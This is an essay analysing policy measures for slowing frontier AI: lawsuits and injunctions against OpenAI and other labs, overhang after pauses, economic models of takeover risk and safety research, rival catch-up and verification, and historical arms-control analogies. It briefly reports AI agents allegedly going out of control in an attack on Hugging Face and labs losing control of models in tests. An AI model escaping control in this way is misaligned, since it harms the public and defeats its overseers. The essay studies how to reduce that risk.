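Dozens of private plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June after prosecutors read the chat logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. Eight more states sued on 14 October, asking for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Texas also sued that month, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. None of these claims has led to a known payment close to the size of the copyright settlement.

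OpenAI could satisfy many of the demands by adding parental controls, age checks and warnings, which take work but do not require a company to train less. The injunctions plaintiffs request can be even narrower. In a case covered by Mondaq's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages In Unauthorized Practice Of Law*, the insurer Nippon Life wants to stop ChatGPT from giving legal help in Illinois, after a former claimant used it in a dispute that produced 58 court filings.

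The claims over Hugging Face are closer to frontier research. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to City & State PA (2026). A public-interest nonprofit sued in September, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). California sued on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

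California's unfair competition law allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. It would be much higher if the court counted every consumer whom OpenAI had misled about its safety.

Investigations can take up a company's time even when penalties are small. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and accuses it of supplying little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, Reuters reported on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Nobody has published how many staff these inquiries occupy. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees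 in September, so 50 people working full time on legal requests would be less than 1% of its staff. The loss would matter more if those 50 were the engineers who run its largest training jobs.

Evidence from one case can also lead to others. During Elon Musk's trial against Sam Altman this spring, more than 50 organizations cited newly revealed evidence when they asked Bonta to reopen his agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

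### Asking a judge to stop development

No lawsuit so far has demonstrably postponed a frontier training run or release. Several plaintiffs are now asking courts to do exactly that.

On 28 September, Florida asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The state's lawyers wrote that AI leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", a line quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had already paused training, and it resumed three days after the filing. The motion was still pending in mid-November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the order would probably not have force outside Florida, because the law behind it provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state". The eight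 states that sued in October want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

The broadest request came on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Suing all five together reduces the risk that one company will lose ground to the others. But Microsoft and Amazon are not defendants, and neither are Chinese developers, who could catch up during a long freeze.

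The nonprofits first have to show that the dispute belongs in court. They say they had to divert resources from other work because of the companies' conduct, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. When a Hawaii resident tried to block ChatGPT in the state in 2025, OpenAI answered that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president (Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*). A judge may well hesitate to freeze a whole industry under a general law about business practices. The plaintiffs' best evidence is that the companies themselves describe the danger as catastrophic and have already lost control of their models in tests.

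An injunction could cause more delay than any payment to date, because a company can't spend more to continue. A preliminary injunction could take effect before trial. The company would appeal at once, though, so the delay might last only until a higher court suspended the order.

### Laws that widen or limit liability

California has barred developers from defending against a claim by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, including carelessness if they sue for negligence.

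Legislators have also considered protecting developers from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organizations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defense in injury suits unless they had caused the harm intentionally, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another version, summarized by Plural Policy, would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Business groups and the state's consumer attorneys both opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

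The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September appears to have dropped this shield. The California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments, starting in January. A good assessment could still help a developer argue in a negligence case that it had been careful, but that argument would not be a defense under strict liability.

More liability may be coming. Democrats won attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November (Lau et al.), and a business leaders' group has asked Congress for AI liability rules. The new attorneys general could continue their predecessors' cases, settle them or bring new ones.

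### Small and foreign developers

Legal costs burden small developers most, as they do under licensing, but the threat of damages deters large ones more. A start-up with $20 million can lose at most $20 million, so it has less reason than Google to fear a disaster that costs billions. Lawyers also prefer to sue defendants who can pay. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap in deterrence, because a small developer would need the same coverage as a large one to do equally dangerous work. It would also keep many newcomers out.

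Foreign developers are harder to reach through lawsuits. An American court can hear a claim over harm in the United States, but a plaintiff who wins still needs assets to collect from. Alibaba, which does business there, is more exposed than a Chinese start-up that only publishes its model's weights. Plaintiffs could instead sue an American company that runs the start-up's model for customers. The start-up might then lose some American business, but it could still train models in China.

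## Is time gained now lost again later?

Most estimates of delay so far leave out overhang. If chips and methods accumulate during a restraint, companies can use them all at once when it ends, and some of the months gained are lost. felipecalerof calls this burst of progress a snapback and says investors can make it larger, because cheaper training raises the expected return and attracts more money.

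### Stopping construction or stopping use

Suppose a law forbids training runs larger than today's for one year, while compute grows 5x and methods improve 3x, the rates used earlier. Companies keep installing chips, so when the law expires they can start a run with five times as many operations and methods three times as efficient, as they could have without the law. Milestones due during the year arrive late. Later ones are delayed only by the time it takes to finish the new runs, plus any time lost because companies couldn't learn from the models they skipped.

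Now suppose the law instead stops anyone from making new AI chips. After a year, companies have better methods but the same chips, and later milestones arrive about seven months late. Companies would struggle to recover those months, because existing factories have limited capacity and a new one takes four to five years to build.

| Restraint | What builds up while it lasts | What companies can do when it ends |
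|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | Chips and methods | Start much larger runs at once |
| Ban on research, with customers still served | Chips, and some methods | Move chips from customers to research |
| Ban on new data centers | Methods, and chips if factories keep making them | Install stored chips as fast as buildings and power allow |
| Pause in chip production | Methods and chip designs | Wait for factories to make more chips |

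Measures that reduce developers' income also leave few unused chips, because the companies never order them.

An overhang causes problems even before a restraint ends. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to build models above the permitted level, and each would gain more by doing so. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them. Before that point, a government would have to either let capability rise or restrict chip production and research themselves, which would be much more burdensome. felipecalerof prefers a limit that rises gradually, because it relieves some of the pressure along the way.

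### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, is the most detailed analysis of how to use a delay. Its model uses an example from the AI Futures Project, in which going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover.

At full speed, a company in the model uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of progress. Better AI models also help build their successors, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

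The danger in each month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability and v is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of that level in use, which accrues with every month the company stays there. The term k(F) · v comes from *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behavior nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. Bostrom introduced this distinction in an earlier book, and some writers call step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) explains.

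Suppose, for illustration, that the current model carries a risk of 1% a month and the step to the next model adds 5%. A company that takes the step after six months runs a total risk of about 11%, and one that waits 12 months runs about 17%. The longer wait reduces total risk only if research in the extra six months removes more than six percentage points from the risks still ahead.

Early in Gan's scenario, waiting adds little danger because the first model's danger is about 0.24% a month. Three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, when the company covers the upper half of the capability range. Late in the period, the current model is already very dangerous and less future danger is left to protect against. If safety research continues at its usual share, a pause after month 15.9 adds more danger than it removes.

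### Following the same path with an eighth of the compute

Suppose the company stops capability research for a year at the start, then resumes it with half its compute, as before. It now has four times as many chips. By Gan's equations, it covers the whole range in about 11 months instead of 18 and finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The overhang therefore cancels almost seven of the 12 months of delay.

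Gan would instead make the company resume at its original pace. If it began with 100 units of compute, it would have used 50 for capability research. After a year it has 400 units, so it needs only one-eighth of them to supply the same 50. Its compute keeps growing at the same rate, so one-eighth is also enough at every later stage. Every milestone then arrives exactly 12 months late, and the company can use the other seven-eighths for safety research or customers. If compute grew only 2.5x a year, the company would need one-fifth for capability research.

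Gan calls this policy "learn-then-replay". It makes the extra chips useful for safety, but only if the government keeps control after the pause. Inspectors would have to limit the company to an eighth of its compute for 18 months, even though it could go faster by using more. They would also have to ensure that the much larger safety budget was not used for capability research.

The strictest version puts all compute into safety research for the first year, and all but the necessary eighth after that. It leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Over five years they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received, and the loss is that small only because Gan expects AI services to be worth far more in the later years.

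He also assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule, which is doubtful because customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs. A company with no sales for 30 months would struggle to keep quadrupling its compute every year. Without that growth, an eighth of its compute would not be enough to follow the original path.

### What the results assume about safety research

Gan asks whether a government can keep two promises at once: that the combined danger from three leading companies never exceeds 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% each, and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late, the time a rival might take to catch up.

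By the end, safety research must have cut the final model's state hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to do this. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both promises.

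| Productivity the government can count on (Gan's assumption = 1) | What it can promise |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Both promises cannot hold together |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Gan's results do not settle it |
| 0.69 | The strictest version works, with 8% risk and 13% of five-year value lost |
| 1 | A cheaper version works, with 8% risk and 4.1% of five-year value lost |

In the version that gives up less value, the company does only safety research for 7.5 months. It then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

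Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this. He derived the figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that a well-run slowdown could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. After a year at 8.3% a month, 36% of the later danger remains, which brings the risk down to 40%. Because his results assume that a year of safety research would work, they cannot confirm that it would, but they do show how much a government could achieve if it did.

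Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that in that case, a fixed limit on capability research that uses up the permitted year would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. Customers' losses also depend on how long the full-speed period lasts. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, customers lose 43% of five-year value under the strictest version.

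### How companies would have to use the time

The benefit of a pause depends heavily on what the company does with its compute. The table applies Gan's assumed productivity to a 12-month pause at the start of the period.

| Use of compute during the pause | Cut in danger at every later level |
|---|---|
| All for customers | 40% |
| Usual 5% for safety research | 64% |
| Safety research takes over the capability share, for 55% in total | 89% |
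| All for safety research | 94% |

The first row is not zero because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what companies learn from watching their deployed models. That share is a guess. If companies learn less this way, a pause that lets them only serve customers would add very little safety, though it is the simplest kind of pause to inspect.

The safety work also has to help with models that do not exist yet. If half of safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises across the period, Gan's policy can deliver both promised results only if safety research is more productive than he assumes. That favors methods that still work on stronger models, such as ways to detect deception, over repairs to one model's faults. The flaws OpenAI fixed during its September pause will stay fixed, but a stronger model might find others.

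### A rival's catch-up time shrinks during a pause

The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as it catches up, because copying yields less as the gap shrinks.

Take a follower whose own research proceeds at a constant speed. If u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from its own research when the leader stops, then

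catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u.

If copying accounts for 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. This shows how the AI Futures Project's two estimates could both be right, but it doesn't independently test them, because Gan chose the rate of copying to fit them.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but each side's stock of chips keeps growing. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it broke the agreement after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

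In Gan's example, inspection becomes too expensive to support a voluntary agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on how much each government values control of AI, and Gan has no evidence on that. The mechanism does not depend on those values, and it strengthens the case for pausing chip production too, since growth in the follower's compute is what shortens its catch-up time in the model.

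How much danger a joint pause removes depends on what happens afterward. With a 24-month pause, the global risk is 7% if the first country to complete the transition ends the danger for both. If the second country still has to go through the same dangerous period, with weaker safety research, the risk is 79%.

### When does delay reduce the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more skeptical of slowing down in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They study technology as a whole and argue that standing still is not safe once some risky technology exists. In the 2024 version, they argue that faster growth can reduce total risk because the world spends less time at each level of technology and because richer societies will sacrifice more for safety.

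According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing risky experiments forward does not in itself change their total danger. By the same reasoning, a pause that only delays the same steps does not change the danger from taking them. The passage makes an exception for danger that rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, if the monthly danger rises with the square of the speed, a company that covers the same ground in half the time faces four times the monthly danger for half as long, which doubles the total.

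This could make an overhang worse than a simple loss of time. Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed and finds the opposite. In his scenario, a year-long pause at the start reduces the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company then rushes through the most dangerous levels, spending less time at each. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. A company in a hurry probably tests each model less, which is a reason to worry about a burst of progress after a pause.

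Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also concerns growth that speeds up all technologies, including protective ones, so it is weaker evidence against a rule that slows capability research while safety research continues.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who will die without better medicine. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it now would be better for them than never launching it as long as the risk of killing everyone were below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly 40 years. When he lets safety improve with time, a delay is often worthwhile. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system to study, still quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore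 follow an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which they build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's result depends on leaving out future generations. Bostrom notes that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

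He also places the main danger at launch, whereas in Gan's model, building and testing each AI system is already dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, supports Gan. A company that rushes to build a system, planning to be careful before deploying it, could lose control of it while building or testing it.

### Save restraint for later, or slow down now?

Bostrom and felipecalerof would save the strongest restraint for a stage when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. In Gan's model, waiting for the best moment within that stage gains little. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, a year-long pause that moves research compute into safety works best right at the Automated Coder, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers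 learn early becomes useless, the best time to start is month 9.2. Starting then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once. A government would lower the risk by only three percentage points by waiting, and could raise it by far more if it started too late.

Rivals are another reason not to wait until the very end to slow down. In Gan's companion paper, rules that slow the leader mostly at high capability can raise global risk, because they let the follower catch up just when its models are most dangerous.

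These results concern the months after the Automated Coder and do not show whether to slow down years earlier. *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) makes the case for doing so. Lukas Gloor thought that "crunch time", the period when safety work matters most, might already have begun in 2023, and he asked people who wanted to wait what sign they were waiting for. He argued that slowing down too early might still be fine, but slowing down too late cannot be undone. Even if everyone recognized the critical period, a compute cap could not keep the world in it, because methods would keep improving, so more time would have to come from starting earlier.

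Gloor also replied to the overhang objection. While companies are still raising their spending on training, they could train much larger models at any time by spending more, so a restraint adds little to the jump that is already possible. A restraint creates a serious new overhang only if dangerous AI arrives after spending has reached its limit. This reply is weaker now than in 2023, because the leading companies have already made much of the possible increase in spending.

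A six-month pause in 2023 would have ended at least three years before the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder. But those dates are uncertain, and officials may recognize the milestone late. A mild limit that starts now, tightens as AI takes over more of the research, and stays in force through the dangerous period would depend less on good timing than a single short pause. It would also avoid a political risk Bostrom raises, that people who see one pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one that would have helped.

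## Do partial measures lead to a global halt or take its place?

A partial measure can affect the chance of a global halt as well as the date when dangerous AI arrives. If a six-month pause makes a treaty more likely, it is more valuable than the delay alone. But the pause could do more harm than good if it convinces voters that the government has dealt with the problem.

### The two arguments

The stepping-stone case has four premises:

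1. A halt needs inspectors, legal precedents, a voting coalition and some trust between rivals, and governments have little of any of these.
2. Governments acquire them mainly by practicing restraint on a smaller scale.
3. A country that restrains itself shows its rivals that restraint is possible.
4. The political support that a partial measure builds lasts long enough to be used again.

The substitute case has four premises of its own:

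1. Politicians restrain AI when the public demands it, and a partial measure satisfies some of that demand.
2. Campaigners and legislators who spend their effort on a partial measure have less left for a halt.
3. If one party sponsors the measure, the other party learns to oppose the cause.
4. The dangerous work continues in the meantime.

Both arguments can be right about different measures. *How to think about slowing AI* says that some kinds of slowing make later slowing more likely and others less likely. The essay rejects an American moratorium. One reader objected that countries could build treaties on such a precedent, and its author agreed that this should count in the moratorium's favor.

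A simple calculation indicates when the political effect matters most. Let H be the amount by which a halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and R the smaller reduction from the partial measure alone. If the measure changes the chance of a halt from p to p′, its net benefit is

(p′ − p) · H + (1 − p′) · R.

Suppose H is 40 percentage points and p is 10%. A measure with an R of 2 points is worth having unless it cuts the chance of a halt to about 5% or less. If R is only 0.1 points, a fall from 10% to 9.7% would make the measure harmful. The state data center pauses probably delay frontier AI by days, so their value depends almost entirely on how they affect later politics.

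### The 1963 test ban

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests, and all three stopped testing while they talked. This informal moratorium had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it in 1961. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which the instruments of the time could not always tell apart from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance.

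The 1963 Partial Test Ban moved the superpowers' nuclear tests underground, which ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public when it turned up in milk and children's teeth. The campaign for a full ban then lost much of its support, but weapons development continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. To win over his military chiefs and the Senate, President Kennedy had promised a vigorous program of underground testing, which the treaty still allowed.

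The 1963 treaty did lead to some further restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated that treaty's aim of ending all tests, and in 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A majority of members tried in 1991 to turn the 1963 treaty into a full ban, but failed because the United States and Britain opposed the change and each held a veto.

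National pauses on nuclear testing achieved more. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1991. A year later the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause. The law allowed a limited number of tests after that, then banned testing from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that month. It isn't in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it. The US Senate refused in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025.

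This history only partly supports the view that partial measures take the place of a full halt. Nobody was offering a verifiable full test ban in 1963, so the partial ban did not displace an imminent agreement. But it did remove the public pressure that might have produced a full ban sooner. The testing pauses of the 1990s worked much better, but they came as the Cold War ended and both governments had less reason to race.

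### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty also began with a partial measure. In 1987 two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and foam, by about the end of the century. In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries agreed to finish by 1996. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

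Several things led countries to expand the first limits on CFCs. Scientists measured continued damage to the ozone layer after the first agreement, so the partial cut did not make the problem look solved. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined the treaty within two years.

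The treaty's procedure mattered too. Members had to review the science at least every four years, and they could tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them without new ratification.

| | Partial Test Ban | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What it left alone at first | Underground tests | Half of CFC use, and several other chemicals |
| Whether the original complaint went away | Mostly, because fallout fell | No, because ozone loss continued |
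| Alternatives to the restricted activity | Underground testing | Other chemicals, within a few years |
| How members could tighten it | By amendment, with a veto for three founders | By a two-thirds vote after regular reviews |
| Treatment of outsiders | No penalty, and France and China kept testing in the atmosphere | Trade limits, later combined with financial help |

An earlier ozone measure looks more like a substitute for broader action. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew, and there was little pressure for wider limits until the mid-1980s.

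Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies control an important input. But governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, as they saw nuclear weapons, and a company that wants to build superintelligence has no harmless replacement to sell instead. Partial measures on AI are therefore less likely to expand the way the ozone agreement did, unless governments change their minds about what they stand to gain from AI.

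### Data center pauses so far

Some state data center pauses have widened and others have lapsed. New York's is the clearest test of whether a weak measure satisfies demand for a stronger one. Governor Hochul's order covers data centers above 50 megawatts and has more exemptions than the legislature's bill. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that the bill would start at 20 megawatts. Assemblyman Bill Conrad, who voted for the bill, said the governor was acting partly "to appease people on this issue" (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation*, 2026). If that was the aim, it has not worked yet, since Dalban reported that lawmakers were still rallying for the stronger bill in December.

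When Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, the issue moved to the towns. Seven local moratoriums were on the ballot there in November, and all of them passed (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). In Texas, by contrast, the environmental regulator lifted a permit freeze after two months, though the incoming governor has promised another.

Leaks can also create demand for wider rules. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis, and uses it to argue for a national moratorium. But a wider data center pause would still restrict only construction, and no state has extended one into a limit on training or research.

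Senator Sanders is the best example of a narrower demand leading to a broader one. He announced his data center moratorium in March and introduced a ban on superintelligence in September. But he was already warning about human extinction in March, so he may have planned to go further all along.

### Do opponents of data centers want limits on AI?

Opposition to local data centers has grown while demand for AI regulation has held steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of adults opposed to a new data center in their area rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If opposition to data centers were increasing demand for AI regulation, both should have risen, although four months may be too short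 to see the effect.

The reasons people give for opposing data centers are mostly local. Lundry reports that in a poll OpenAI paid for, 23% of voters chose higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers and 15% chose harm from AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which 32% cited water or the environment and 18% cited a general distrust of AI.

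Other studies suggest that people's stated reasons understate the connection:

- A survey of 6,872 registered voters found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did (Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026)).
- Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged the other facilities on their own merits but treated data centers as a verdict on the AI industry.
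- In Texas, 62% of rural residents opposed a local data center and 55% expected AI to hurt the economy, compared with 45% and 36% of urban residents (Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*).

But mentioning AI in a poll question about data centers has little effect on the answers. In an April test, 55% opposed building data centers when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it did not, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Many people may think of AI even when the question doesn't mention it.

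The Annenberg figures imply that at least 29% of adults both oppose local data centers (61%) and want more regulation (68%), which is nearly half of the opponents. The minimum overlap is 49% among Democrats but only 12% among Republicans, though the true figures could be much higher. Wanting more regulation also doesn't mean wanting a halt. People who dislike AI because of job losses or children's safety might accept rules on how companies use it while training continues.

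Two polls suggest how companies could settle the dispute over data centers. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay for electricity and reduce local environmental damage. As when nuclear tests moved underground, the public would have less to object to while the work continued. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that opposition to a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the project came with AI safety guardrails. Voters in that survey wanted safety rules but accepted more compute in exchange. This trade would help people who want a slowdown only if the guardrails limited the development of dangerous models.

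Support is also widespread but weak. Lundry describes an experiment in which 57% of voters said that candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote "a lot" or "some". When pollsters first asked a second group whether the issue had influenced them at all, only 33% said yes. Just 3% named it as their most important issue. Legislators may therefore be able to satisfy voters with a modest concession.

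### The risk of belonging to one party

In *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, the critic who feared that the construction ban would tie AI safety to left-wing environmentalism hoped the bill would make a pause easier to discuss in Washington and then fail. Asterisk makes the related argument that addressing safety, jobs and electricity costs in a single bill makes each problem less likely to be solved.

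Polling partly supports the fear of polarization. In a July poll, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, and opposition was growing faster among Democrats (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*). But Annenberg found majorities against local data centers in both parties, and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) places Sanders's position outside the usual left-right divide. The issue leans Democratic but does not yet divide the parties, though it could if Republican leaders made support for data centers a test of loyalty.

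### Has American restraint changed China's position?

Apart from OpenAI's two short pauses, there has been very little American restraint for China to respond to. The US and China announced their AI dialogue during the second pause, but neither government linked the two events.

China was also interested in talks before the pauses. Beijing launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025. Its promise of more cooperation at Shenzhen continues that position, but it has not offered to limit training.

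The premise that rivals will follow remains untested. The AI Futures Project would test it by adjusting American rules to what China does. The United States could tighten its limit on risk if China adopted similar regulation, and relax it if China sped up. The Project also sees value in domestic pacing even if China does not respond at first, because conditions could change and American officials would by then know how to run such a system.

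### What advocates of a halt say about accepting less

Most organizations that campaign for a halt accept partial measures but disagree about which kind. PauseAI (2024), a protest and lobbying group, says that individual countries should pause immediately, and names California as a place to start. It does not expect them to stay paused for long while competitors continue, so it wants a treaty that all UN members sign. It also lists a ban on training with copyrighted material and liability for crimes committed with AI as ways to slow development.

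PauseAI's acceptance of smaller steps fits its strategy. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes the group's mission as creating a global constituency strong enough to win an international pause. By that standard, a campaign that fails to pass a bill can still succeed if it recruits people who will support that pause.

MIRI would accept stages, beginning with transparency, as long as they lead to the agreement it proposes. ControlAI's plan with Conjecture could start with only middle powers, but those countries would still have to restrict the dangerous research itself.

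Some halt advocates have been much more hostile to voluntary company policies. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Critics complained that safety researchers endorsed these policies in public while privately believing that all work toward human-level AI should stop. They also said that Amodei used the policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position in the debate. The argument that partial measures take the place of a halt is most plausible here, because the policies gave officials a respectable alternative that let development continue.

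Federal legislation has caused a similar split. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough.

### Writing measures that can grow

A partial measure is more likely to expand toward a halt if it restricts the dangerous activity rather than a side effect. A rule on electricity prices has achieved its purpose once companies pay their bills. A limit on research compute still serves a purpose after that, and the officials who enforce it learn things they would need to know to enforce a halt.

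How a measure ends also matters. New York's bill would freeze permits for one year but give officials 18 months to report on data centers and recommend further laws, according to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. The freeze could end six months before the report is due. Legislators could instead keep a restriction in force until they have voted on the report. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data and improve transparency.

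Reviews would have to come more often than under the Montreal Protocol. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a fixed threshold loosens by a factor of 81 in four years. Yearly reviews would limit the loosening to a factor of three, if officials could lower the threshold without a new law. National rules should also leave states free to go further, because a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws replaces stronger measures by design.

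Making restraint conditional on what other countries do can make it safer to begin and easier to extend. The 1992 American law restricting nuclear tests allowed them to resume if another country tested. An AI pause could likewise tighten if China accepted inspection and loosen if intelligence agencies found that China was racing. But without reliable inspection, either government could claim that the other had cheated.

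Governments could reuse only part of the verification built for a domestic rule in an international one. China would not trust auditors Washington had placed in American companies, and a government could tamper with equipment in its own data centers in ways a company probably could not. An international rule would therefore need hardware checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. If nobody has prepared these, the AI Futures Project expects that countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips to convince each other that they had stopped. It also wants governments to act early to prevent a large stock of chips from escaping monitoring.

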